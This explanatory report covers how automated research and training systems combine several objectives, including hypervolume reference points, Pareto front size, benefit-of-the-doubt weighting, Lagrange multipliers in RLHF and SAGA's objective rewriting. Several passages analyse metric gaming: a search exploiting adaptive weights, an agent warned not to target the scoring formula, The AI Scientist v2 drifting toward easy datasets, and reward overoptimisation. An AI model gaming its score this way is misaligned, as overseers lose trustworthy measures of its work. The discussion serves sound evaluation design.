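For accuracy and robustness, P is at (0.95, 0.20), Q at (0.60, 0.60) and R at (0.40, 0.80). With the reference point at (0, 0), the region consists of three horizontal strips:

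0.95 × 0.20 + 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.20) + 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.19 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.51

A search can also use hypervolume to choose between candidates, favouring those that add the most area. The area a method adds is the area the front would lose without it. For Q, this is (0.60 − 0.40) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.08, and it depends only on the neighbouring results. For P and R, which lie at the ends of the front, it also depends on the reference point.

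| Reference point (accuracy, robustness) | Area added by P | By Q | By R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| (0, 0.20) | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| (0.345, 0.14) | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.011 |

The last row follows a rule from *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026), which places the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each measure. Q then adds almost four times as much as P and seven times as much as R, although all three added nearly the same amount with the reference point at (0, 0). The same paper notes that a result beyond the reference point adds nothing, as with P in the second row.

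The choice of reference point therefore implies a judgement about how much extreme results are worth compared with balanced ones. A distant reference point generally favours extreme results, while a close one gives more weight to the others (*Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, 2020). If the archive has room for only a few results, the choice also determines which parts of the front they cover (*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, 2013).

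The choice of reference point can decide which of two searches has the larger hypervolume. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets of results on two measures where lower is better. One set contains the extremes (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (6, 6), the balanced set wins by 19 to 11. With the reference point at (11, 11), the extremes win by 96 to 94. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set leads by 44 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails by 48 to 49 when the point moves to (10, 11). A report of a hypervolume should therefore state the reference point and why the researchers chose it.

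### Why fronts stop discriminating

A front is useful only if it excludes most candidates, and it excludes fewer as the number of measures grows. Suppose that n candidates have random values on two independent measures, accuracy and robustness. If the candidates are sorted from highest accuracy to lowest, the k-th is on the front only if it has the highest robustness of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or 5.2 for 100 candidates.

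For more measures, Chen and colleagues give an exact formula that builds on the results for fewer measures:

E(n, d) = [H₁E(n, d−1) + H₂E(n, d−2) + … + H_(d−1)E(n, 1)] / (d − 1)

Here E(n, d) is the expected size of the front, E(n, 1) is 1, and H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2ᵏ + 1/3ᵏ + … + 1/nᵏ. For 100 candidates, H₁ is 5.19 and H₂ is 1.63, so with three measures the front is expected to contain (5.19 × 5.19 + 1.63)/2 = 14.3 candidates.

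| Independent measures | Expected front, 100 candidates | Expected front, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 157 |
| 10 | 94 | 765 |

With two measures, the Pareto front excludes about 95 of 100 candidates. With five it excludes 56, and with ten only 6. Testing more candidates increases the share excluded, but slowly. A widely used approximation for the number of candidates on the front, (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)! for n candidates and d measures, holds only when n is extremely large relative to d. For 100 candidates and ten measures, it gives 2.6 instead of 94.

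Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, calculate that dominance practically disappears at about 2.885 × ln n measures for n candidates, or 13 measures for 100 candidates. One random candidate beats another on all 13 measures with probability 1/2¹³, and 100 candidates form 9,900 ordered pairs, so we would expect only about one case of dominance.

Real measures are rarely independent. The front is smaller than in the table if good programs tend to be good at everything, and larger if the measures compete. Chen and colleagues also consider candidates whose values cannot add up to more than a fixed total. With six such measures, about 95 of 100 candidates are on the front, compared with 59 for six independent ones. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports the same trend in simulations on artificial test problems, where over 90% of the candidates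 in random populations were on the front with 12 or more measures, whatever the population size.

When nearly every candidate is on the front, choosing parents from it amounts to choosing at random, as *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) observes. Noisy measures make this worse by enlarging the front. In a search with 100 candidates and one sound measure, adding four measures that are pure noise raises the expected number on the front from 1 to 44, and 43 of these are there only by luck.

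### How many metrics to give AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's users to return no more than three to five metrics. It warns that with more metrics, almost every program is best at something, and the search spends most of its time on programs that do well on trivial or noisy ones. The table supports such a limit, though five independent metrics would already leave almost half of 100 random programs on the front. Users with more metrics should drop some or combine them, for example by adding them up or using principal component analysis.

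The same guidance reports a case in which separate scores did harm. When users passed the scores on five benchmarks individually, the search could overfit to some of them, whereas passing only the sum "generalized better to unseen benchmarks". Google Cloud gives no figures and does not describe the experiment, so the report is useful practical experience but weak evidence for a general rule.

The AlphaEvolve white paper of May 2025 is more favourable to multiple metrics. Novikov and colleagues write that even if only one metric matters, optimising several "often improves results for the single target metric". They suggest as a possible reason that programs that do well on different metrics often have different structures, so showing them to the language model may lead it to more varied ideas, some of which help with the target.

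Both observations can be true, because Novikov and colleagues describe results on the target metric, while Google Cloud describes results on benchmarks outside the search. The kinds of metrics probably differ too. Metrics that reward different properties, such as speed and simplicity, can supply varied ideas. Five benchmarks for the same ability add less variety, and a program can fit the quirks of each one.

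Summing benchmark scores can make selection more reliable because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose each score is a program's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and errors are all normally distributed with the same variance. A program that leads by 2 points on one benchmark then has an expected lead in quality of 1 point. If it leads by 2 points on the average of five benchmarks, the expected lead is 1.67 points. Keeping the best program for each benchmark therefore means selecting on the less reliable scores.

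A builder could therefore combine several accuracy benchmarks into one sub-score and return robustness and cost separately. Google Cloud also suggests giving the language model the sub-scores as feedback. These show where a program is weak, while a single score determines which programs are kept.

A search can also use a secondary measure only to break ties. For a program that plays a game, Google Cloud proposes a score equal to the number of matches won plus w times the share of possible points scored, with w below 1. One more win then always counts for more than any number of points, but a narrow defeat can still score higher than a heavy one.

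### Six measures of diversity

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve with six metrics at once to search for a program that invents varied groups of people, for example to test how the public might react to a new product. For each topic, the program writes 25 personas, and a language model answers a questionnaire in the role of each one. The answers place each persona in a space that typically has two or three dimensions, such as how threatening and how promising it finds advanced AI.

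No single metric captures a good spread of personas. A few extreme personas can span a large volume and leave the middle empty, and personas that are far apart on average can still leave large gaps. Paglieri and colleagues therefore measured the volume spanned, the share of the space close to a persona, the largest gap, the difference from an even spread, and the average and minimum distances between personas.

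The search ran for 500 iterations on ten "islands", populations of programs that evolve separately. Each island kept its best program for each metric, so the search held up to 60 programs. About every 100 iterations, it replaced the weakest islands with copies of programs from the strongest. The table gives results on ten questionnaires that the search had not used, next to the best result from any of four alternatives, including a large data set based on US population statistics and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten in a single attempt.

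| Metric | Better when | Evolved program | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume spanned | High | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Share of space covered | High | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap | Low | 2.68 | 2.76 |
| Difference from an even spread | Low | 10.08 | 11.86 |
| Average distance | High | 2.72 | 2.56 |

The evolved program was better on all five. The sixth metric, minimum distance, was the noisiest because it depends only on the two most similar personas.

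The search had no metric for realism, so it could have raised diversity by inventing implausible people, but Paglieri and colleagues checked afterwards and found that realism did not suffer much. Three language models rated 93% to 99% of 1,000 personas as realistic. On a standard personality test, 98% of the personas fell within the range of real people's answers, and they covered 63% of that range, compared with 54% for the best alternative. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the language model's tendency to generate typical people kept the search from producing absurd ones.

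The best programs for different metrics also had different designs. The program with the largest volume wrote first-person rules for how a persona behaves, whereas the one with the best coverage described the persona's motives in the third person. This fits the explanation Novikov and colleagues propose. But Paglieri and colleagues did not run the same search with one metric or with an average of the six, so their results cannot show that keeping the scores apart helped. They still averaged the standardised metrics to name a best program overall.

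### Steering by one score and reporting another

Researchers can also keep scores apart by guiding a search with a composite and reporting a different measure, as Feng and colleagues did with their detector system in October 2026. They report the original scientific objective, a loss that compares a detector's noise with a reference detector's on a logarithmic scale and adds penalties for excessive laser power.

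For designs within the power limits, the detector system's mean loss on the eight unseen layouts corresponds to about 1.6 times the reference noise, compared with 2.8 times for the best standard optimiser. The best general-purpose system that evolves programs had a mean loss of 0.540, which corresponds to about 3.5 times the reference noise. The detector system had the lowest loss on every layout.

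The system also preserves variety without separate scores. It takes 64 earlier designs as possible starting points and keeps the four with the lowest loss, plus four that differ as much as possible from those already chosen. Each of the eight gets a three-minute trial, and the best two continue.

The instructions to the AI agent that writes the optimisation programs are less clear than the division between steering and reporting. They call the composite "the only objective", but also tell the agent not to "target the scoring formula instead of the underlying optimization". They give the weights and describe each sub-score in words, but don't give the exact formulas. They list consistency across layouts as a sub-score, while the paper's formula has physical validity instead, so it is uncertain exactly which composite guided the search.

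Neither the prompt nor the good results show that the agent followed the warning. Most of the composite depends on the final loss, so an agent that targeted the formula would also have lowered the loss. When Feng and colleagues ran the system without its science-specific guidance, the mean loss rose to 0.303, but this removed many instructions at once. To test the warning itself, they would have to run the search with and without it and compare how much of each gain in the composite came from a lower loss.

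## Weights chosen separately for each system or task

If people cannot agree on weights for choosing between the members of a Pareto front, a builder can still calculate one score per system by using adaptive weights, where each system gets its own set of weights.

### The most favourable weights

Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2007), in *An Introduction to ‘Benefit of the Doubt’ Composite Indicators*, explain the best-known method of this kind. It gives each system the weights that make its composite as high as possible, provided that no system scores above 1 under those weights. For system k, with sub-scores s₁(k) to sₙ(k), the builder solves a linear programme, which finds the highest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints:

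maximise w₁s₁(k) + … + wₙsₙ(k)

subject to w₁s₁(j) + … + wₙsₙ(j) ≤ 1 for every system j, and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every sub-score i

The weights need not add up to 1. A score of 0.8 means that even the weights that suit a system best give it only 80% of what they give the leading system. Changing a measure's units, for example from seconds to minutes, changes the weights but not the composite. Moving a measure's zero point does change the scores.

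Each row of the next table shows how methods P, Q and R score under the weights chosen for one of them.

| Weights chosen for | Measures with weight | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Accuracy alone | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Q | Accuracy and robustness equally | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | Robustness alone | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Each method scores 1 in its own row, so the three tie. Separate weighting can still identify a result that loses under all weights. Method S from the earlier examples, with sub-scores of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, scores at most 0.58. Adding failed candidates such as S could reverse a Borda ranking, but here S leaves the other scores unchanged because Q beats it on every measure.

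Cherchye and colleagues recommend the method for cases where nobody knows the right weights. They treat a country's relative strength in an area as evidence that the country prioritises it, so fixed weights might penalise the country for pursuing its own aims. A team that built R for changing data could make the same complaint about a score based mostly on accuracy. The OECD also sees a political advantage, because policy-makers cannot call the weights unfair when any others would have given their country a lower score.

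In automated research, a system's strength on a measure is poor evidence that the measure was a priority. Its accuracy, for example, may be high only because accuracy was easy to raise. The method can also hide a severe weakness. P would still score 1 if its robustness fell from 0.20 to 0. P and R tie, but this does not mean that they are equally good, because P's score rests on accuracy and R's on robustness. The OECD also points out that the scores do not show progress by the leaders. P's score would stay at 1 even if its accuracy rose to 1.00.

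### Lower limits on each share

A builder can restore a ranking by limiting the weights. Cherchye and colleagues prefer to limit each sub-score's share of the composite, wᵢsᵢ(k) divided by the total, because shares do not depend on units.

Suppose each of P's three sub-scores must supply at least 25% of its composite. P's composite is then highest when accuracy supplies 50% and the other two supply 25% each. R's sub-scores are 0.42, 4.00 and 0.77 times P's, and the average of these ratios, weighted by the shares, is 1.40, so R would score 1.40 times as much as P under P's weights. Since R's composite may not exceed 1, P's is 1/1.40 = 0.713.

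| Minimum share for each sub-score | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.829 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| One third | 0.578 | 0.968 | 0.764 |

A minimum of 10% changes nothing, 20% separates P from the others, and 25% gives a full ranking with Q first. These limits are much harsher on a very low sub-score than they look. If a sub-score must supply a share L, the composite cannot exceed

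sᵢ(k) / (L × the best sᵢ of any system)

With a minimum of 25%, a method with a robustness of 0.02 could score no more than 0.02/(0.25 × 0.80) = 0.10. A method with a robustness of 0 would score 0, as it would under a geometric mean.

Cherchye and colleagues tested several kinds of limit on the Technology Achievement Index, using the opinions of 21 experts. Without limits, 9 of 34 countries scored 100%. Only 4 did when each indicator's share had to stay between the lowest and highest share that any expert had given it (5% to 20% for patents, for example). Singapore's score fell from 100% to 14% under these limits. It stayed at 100% when the limits only ranked the indicators by importance, and fell to 9% when they restricted the ratios between shares. Cherchye and colleagues argue that experts can agree on limits more easily than on exact weights, but Singapore's results suggest that the form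 of the limits needs as much discussion as the numbers.

### Cross-evaluation and common weights

Cross-evaluation scores each system with every system's weights, then averages that system's scores. The column averages in the first table are 0.736 for P, 0.794 for Q and 0.807 for R, so R ranks first.

This order depends on which weights the software returns because, as the OECD notes, a system with a score of 1 may have more than one best set of weights. R also scores 1 under the weights in Q's row. If the software returns those weights for R, the averages become 0.972 for P, 0.877 for Q and 0.807 for R, and P moves from last to first. The builder therefore needs a second rule for choosing between equally good sets of weights. The first table uses the set that gives the other systems the lowest total score.

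Another fix is to derive one set of weights for all systems from the data, for instance the set that brings their scores as close as possible to what each would get under its own weights. For P, Q and R, the resulting weights are 0.2 for robustness, 0.8 for reproducibility and 0 for accuracy. All three systems tie again, with a weighted sum of 0.56. If every measure must have a weight of at least 0.2, P and Q tie and R trails by less than 1%. Common weights make scores comparable, but choosing them to suit every system favours weights under which the systems hardly differ.

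*Geometric composite indicators with compromise Benefit-of-the-Doubt weights* (Verbunt and Rogge, 2018) combines the most and least favourable weights to show how unbalanced a country's results are. In a simple version for the example, the least favourable weights count only the measure on which a method trails the leader furthest, so P gets 0.25 of the leader's score, Q 0.63 and R 0.42. Publishing these figures next to the three scores of 1 would reveal P's weakness.

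### The Token Efficiency Index

A recent use of benefit of the doubt concerns spending on AI, not research. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, score how efficiently organisations buy tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for. All three work at Yasu, a company that offers the index through its own dashboard. They used 120 days of data from 39 organisations and three metrics:

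- the share of input that came from a cache, which stores text for cheaper reuse
- how much cached text the organisation read for each unit it stored
- the share of tokens that went to the most expensive third of models, where lower is better

Seven organisations scored 1, several of them with nearly all the weight on one metric. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking under equal weights. This is partly because organisations that did well on caching tended to do somewhat worse on one or both of the other metrics, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights.

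One extreme organisation can set the standard for all the others, so Wong and colleagues also compared each organisation with 15 randomly drawn peers, repeated this 500 times and averaged the scores.

| | Equal weights | Benefit of the doubt | Random groups of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with equal weights | – | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Rank of organisation 23 | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Rank of organisation 27 | 8 | 32 | 8 |

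Organisation 23 was close to the best at reusing cached input but relied heavily on expensive models. The data do not show whether its work needed those models, so we cannot tell whether it deserves 34th or 2nd place.

Wong and colleagues find the closer agreement under random groups reassuring. This agreement suggests that the groups soften the most extreme weights, but they acknowledge that they have no independent measure of efficiency to check any of the rankings. Ties also remain a problem, as 13 of the 39 organisations get 100 on the published scale from 0 to 100, and 36 get more than 90.

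### Weights that depend on the task and the report

Weights can also vary with the task. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, test AI systems on 140 tasks that each require a research report based on text and images. The composite has three modules with fixed weights:

- report quality (0.20)
- support from the cited sources and correct use of the images supplied with the task (0.50)
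- agreement between the report's text and the images it includes (0.30)

Inside the first module, the weights for readability, insight, coherence and structure vary. They start equal, and the weight for dimension d becomes

W_d = e^(v_d + g_d) / Σ e^(v + g)

A language model sets the adjustments v after reading the question and the type of report. The adjustments g depend on the report and raise the weight of its weak dimensions, the opposite of benefit-of-the-doubt weighting. For example, if structure scores below 0.5, its g is 1, and its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.48 if there are no other adjustments.

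A report that scores 0.4 on structure and 0.8 on the other three dimensions gets 0.70 for quality under equal weights and 0.61 under the adjusted weights. Because the quality module has a fixed weight of 0.20, the difference lowers the overall score by only 1.8 points out of 100. That is still more than the 1.18 points between the top two of the 28 systems.

The published results do not fully follow this design. The evaluator's code searches for capitalised section names in a lower-case list, so it never finds the required sections and raises the weight of structure for every report.

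Huang and colleagues checked how much the weights matter in several ways:

| Change | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|
| Moving 0.10 of weight between two modules (six versions) | 0.978 on average |
| Equal weights for the three modules | 0.967 |
| Geometric mean of the modules | 0.938 |
| Composite limited by the lowest module | 0.755 |
| Varying the quality weights by up to 30% (ranking on quality only) | 0.999 on average |

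Only equal module weights changed which system ranked first, by swapping the top two. The first four rows are approximate, because the module scores came from a later run than the published overall scores. The last row concerns the adaptive weights. Weighting the four dimensions equally left the quality ranking similarly stable, so choosing weights for each task made almost no difference to which systems ranked highest on quality, though it may matter for individual reports.

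The AI judge is a larger source of error. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same reports five times, the consistency of its quality scores was 0.30 for one set and 0.15 for another, where 1 means perfect agreement. Human judgements do not yet show which module weights are best, because the differences in a pilot with 20 pairs of reports were too small. The composite matched the human verdict in 40% of cases with the original weights and in 38% to 45% with six alternatives.

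### How a search could exploit adaptive weights

A search that used benefit of the doubt as its score would need a frozen set of reference results, because a leader's score could not otherwise rise above 1. Suppose P, Q and R are the reference set, the search starts from Q, and there are no limits on shares. The edit used earlier, which adds 0.05 to accuracy and takes 0.03 from robustness, raises the score from 1.000 to 1.021. The reverse edit, which takes 0.05 from accuracy and adds 0.03 to robustness, also raises it, to 1.011. An edit and its exact reverse cannot both raise a weighted sum with fixed weights, but they can here because the weights move towards whichever measure has improved.

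The score therefore rewards specialisation in either direction. If the search repeats the first edit, it keeps all eight versions, as it did with the arithmetic mean. A minimum share of 25% would stop it after six versions, with accuracy at 0.90 and robustness at 0.42.

A system could also raise its score by influencing the weights. If the section check in MMDeepResearch-Bench worked, a report that had all its sections and scored 0.8 on the other three dimensions could raise its quality score from 0.65 to 0.72 by improving its structure score from 0.49 to 0.50. Nearly all of that gain would come from the change in weights. A research system that picks its own questions might likewise favour those for which the language model gives the most weight to the system's strengths.

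These are inferences from the formulas. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested whether systems change their behaviour when they know how the weights are set. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which The AI Scientist v2 shifted towards easy data sets, but that experiment did not involve weights. A builder who wants weights to vary by task can remove most of the opportunity for gaming by choosing the tasks independently of the system and setting each task's weights before the system starts work.

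## Weights and objectives that change during a search

A team may set its weights carefully and still find during a search that one measure is far easier to raise than expected. Some teams therefore adjust the weights as the search runs, using either a formula or the advice of an AI model that reads the results. A few recent systems also let AI models write new objectives.

### Weights that follow a target

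The best-established kind of self-adjusting weight starts from a requirement, such as a robustness of at least 0.54. The constraint method rejects candidates that miss the requirement, whereas this method makes robustness count for more until they meet it. Suppose the search maximises accuracy plus w times robustness. After each round, the program updates w:

w ← max(0, w + η(t − s))

Here s is the current robustness, t is the target and η is the step size. The weight w, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while robustness is below the target, falls while it is above, and never drops below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this update as standard for training language models under constraints.

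In the earlier example, an edit added 0.05 to accuracy and subtracted 0.03 from robustness. This edit raises the score when w is below 0.05/0.03 = 1.67, and reversing it raises the score when w is above that. Suppose the search starts from method Q after five edits and makes two such edits per round, in whichever direction raises the score. Suppose also that the step size is 5.

| Round | Accuracy | Robustness | Target minus robustness | Old weight | New weight |
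|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 1.50 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.95 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.57 | −0.03 | 2.10 | 1.95 |

After round 3, the weight is falling but still above 1.67, so robustness climbs to 0.63 before it starts to fall. The same six rounds then repeat. Over a full cycle, the average accuracy is 0.70 and the average robustness is exactly 0.54, but no single round has those values. A team that stops at an arbitrary round could get a robustness anywhere from 0.45 to 0.63.

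The general theory has the same limitation, since its usual guarantees concern averages over the whole run. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that nobody can average the parameters of a large model this way. It instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a model breaks the limit. In the example, a penalty of 2 per unit of missing robustness would make the search stop at 0.54. A penalty of 1.5 would be too weak, and the search would continue until accuracy reached 1.00. A fixed penalty therefore works only if the builder already knows roughly what the trade-off is, whereas a multiplier can find it.

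*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the use of multipliers to weight several reward models, which are programs that score text in place of human judges. The team trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics, not used in training, stood in for human judgement.

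When the researchers trained on either score alone, the held-out average first rose and then fell. They call that score's value when the average began to fall its proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers estimated the pair jointly from all the runs.

The researchers then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while hitting both proxy points. The weights could also become negative, so a score counted against the model once that score had passed its proxy point. This version did better on the held-out average than fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned the fixed weights over ten runs, as many as they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long.

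However, the targets had to be accurate. When they were 10% too low, the held-out average levelled off at a lower value, and when they were 10% too high, training pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. The weights can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the smooth function Moskovitz and colleagues used to keep weights between −1 and 1 left them high for too long after the model had met its targets. The paper's method instead cuts the weights off at those limits.

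A builder who uses multipliers has to specify where each score stops being useful, rather than how much it should count. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that finding those points requires at least some access to the true measure.

### Weights that follow the course of training

Other methods need no targets and derive the weights from what happens during training. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for correct, short and clear answers. They compared two methods of their own with three sets of fixed weights, under three training algorithms.

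The first method keeps the user's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor grows with the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the Pareto front. In nine comparisons with the same weights and no factor, this method was better on all three goals in four and gave mixed results in five. The factor is the same for all three rewards, so it cannot change the trade-off rate between them. One of the algorithms, GRPO, also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which should largely cancel the factor.

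The second method does change the weights relative to one another. For each reward i, it calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that reward fastest. It then updates the weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × e^(c × Iᵢ), where Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

A reward gains weight if its gradient is steep and points the same way as the others. The constant c sets how fast the weights change, and the method rescales them to add up to 1. In training, the weight for short answers fell from 0.33 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

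The next table compares these learned weights with one of the fixed sets (0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the other two objectives). Each cell gives accuracy, average length in tokens, and clarity. The last column comes from the experiment on the first method, which used the same fixed weights but different training settings, including a constant learning rate.

| Algorithm | Learned weights | Fixed weights, same settings | Fixed weights, settings of the first experiment |
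|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

Under the same settings, the learned weights did better than the fixed weights on every goal except accuracy with RLOO. They also reached their best results in about 9% fewer training steps. But with the other settings, the fixed weights did about as well under GRPO and produced much shorter answers under the other two algorithms, so the training settings mattered at least as much as the weights. In further tests where all methods used the same constant learning rate, Lu, Wang and colleagues report that the learned weights again gave the best trade-offs overall.

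They also found little gain for two models in which shorter answers reduced accuracy. The update rule suggests one reason for concern in such cases. Suppose the gradient for accuracy is (2, 0) and the gradient for robustness is (−1, 0.5). Then I is 2 for accuracy and −0.75 for robustness, so robustness loses weight because it conflicts with the stronger reward. A team that included robustness to limit optimisation for accuracy would want robustness to gain weight instead.

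In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a signal that takes much less compute. They point out that a model learns to earn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly all answers in a batch get the same reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise, yet under fixed weights they still influence training. The method therefore weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and recalculates the weights for every batch.

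Dividing by the mean gives more weight to rarely earned rewards. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.3 whether 90% or 10% of answers earn it, but its coefficient of variation is 0.33 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it gets nine times the weight when it is rarely earned. This shifts effort towards rewards the model seldom earns, including any it earns only by luck.

He, Bi and colleagues trained two small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps while format was still improving, so their method shifted weight to the format reward. In four comparisons, accuracy on the tool-use benchmark BFCL-V4 was 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points higher than with equal fixed weights. The gains are small, but the method adds almost no computation.

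Neither the gradients nor the coefficient of variation shows how important a measure is. He, Bi and colleagues let users multiply the changing weights by fixed priority weights, which keeps a team's judgement in the formula. The trade-off rate still changes, because it depends on the product of the two weights. Rules of this kind suit training in which all the measures can improve together and the only problem is the order in which the model learns them. If the measures conflict, a rule that follows learning progress can set a trade-off between them that nobody chose.

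### Rewriting the objectives

No change of weights can protect a quality that the score omits. SAGA, a system presented by Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, therefore changes the list of objectives as well. It has two loops. The inner loop searches for good candidates under the current objectives, by default with a language model that proposes new candidates based on the best earlier ones. The outer loop then revises the objectives:

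1. An analyser examines the candidates and reports what is wrong with them.
2. A planner proposes new objectives or weights in response.
3. An implementer writes and tests code that calculates each new objective.
4. The inner loop runs again with the revised score.

Scientists can approve both the analysis and the plan ("co-pilot"), comment only on the analysis ("semi-pilot"), or leave everything to the system ("autopilot").

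One task was to design antibiotics against the bacterium *E. coli*. SAGA began with objectives such as high predicted activity, low toxicity and novelty. When Du and colleagues ran the inner loop alone, with these objectives fixed, it raised predicted activity but lowered drug-likeness, a standard estimate of whether a molecule resembles known drugs. The optimiser multiplies its scores to penalise candidates that score poorly on any of them, but drug-likeness was not among those scores.

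In autopilot mode, SAGA's analyser reported that activity and drug-likeness were negatively correlated among the candidates, and that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and the next candidates scored well on both activity and drug-likeness. Du and colleagues hid their evaluation metrics from SAGA during the run. The comparison still favours SAGA somewhat, because one of those metrics was drug-likeness and SAGA had by then added its own version of it.

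Laboratory tests were more independent. Du and colleagues had 28 of SAGA's top compounds made. Four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four did minimal harm to two types of human cell at its effective dose. It differs strongly from known antibiotics, but it would need to be more potent to become a drug.

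In a second task, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of the 24 nanobodies tested bound to it. The composite score SAGA had built separated these three from the other 21 with a p-value of 0.03, while no single metric reached 0.05. This is weak evidence that the composite predicts binding better than its parts, because there were only three binders and a result just below 0.05 can differ very little from one just above it.

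All the compounds and nanobodies tested in the laboratory came from SAGA, so the tests show that it can produce working candidates. To show that changing the objectives helped, Du and colleagues would also have needed to test candidates from the version with fixed objectives.

In a chemical engineering task, a search for a way to separate two liquids was scored only on product purity, and its designs included equipment that had no effect on the separation. After SAGA added objectives such as capital cost, the designs became cheaper, and purity stayed high with slight variations. But the results also depended on the weights SAGA gave the new objectives, and some results varied more when people were less involved.

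### Combining 42 objectives by agreement

SAGA replaces one set of objectives with the next, whereas Zhang and colleagues, in their study of solvers for 3-SAT logic puzzles, combine the old objectives with the new ones. A 3-SAT solver must find true or false values for N variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. Their solvers treat the variables as a physical system that evolves until it settles on a solution, and the search changes the equations of that system.

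The search uses four AI agents, all based on GPT-5.2. A planner chooses which earlier designs to build on, and a designer writes the new solvers. An objective agent writes new scoring functions, or objectives, and a meta-agent reviews them and advises on what the next one should measure. The search produced 414 designs and ended with 42 objectives, one of them written by a human expert. The early objectives predicted the resources needed to solve large puzzles from results on small ones, while later ones mostly rewarded the largest size a solver had handled.

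The system combines them as follows:

1. Each objective ranks all the designs.
2. For each pair of objectives, the system calculates Kendall's τ, the share of design pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.
3. Each objective gets a weight proportional to max(median τ, 0) × 0.9^age, where the median is over its τ with every other objective and age is the number of rounds since its creation.
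4. A weighted Borda count, which here is a weighted average of ranks, gives the consensus ranking.

Suppose there are three objectives. The first is new and has a median τ of 0.4, the second has the same median but is five rounds old, and the third has a median of −0.1. Their weights are 63%, 37% and 0%. The meta-agent can also multiply any weight by a number it chooses, including zero.

Design 340, which led the consensus ranking, was much faster than the original solver, even after Zhang and colleagues had tuned the original. On new puzzles with 1,810 variables, it needed a median of 125,000 steps, compared with 3.1 million for the original. With 2,560 variables, it needed 655,000, while the original had solved fewer than half after 25 million.

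All the puzzles in the search had been built around a hidden solution, and design 340's advantage did not carry over to every other kind. It was faster again on an easier set, but on hard puzzles of 640 variables without a hidden solution it needed 124,000 steps, compared with 71,000 for the tuned original. Changing the objectives 41 times did not prevent this, because every objective used results from the same family of puzzles.

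### Why design 247 ranked second

The expert's objective predicted how much computation each solver would need at 2,000 variables by fitting two curves to that solver's measured results. One was a power law, in which computation grows as the number of variables raised to a fixed power, and the other was exponential. The objective combined the two predictions, giving more weight to the curve that fit better.

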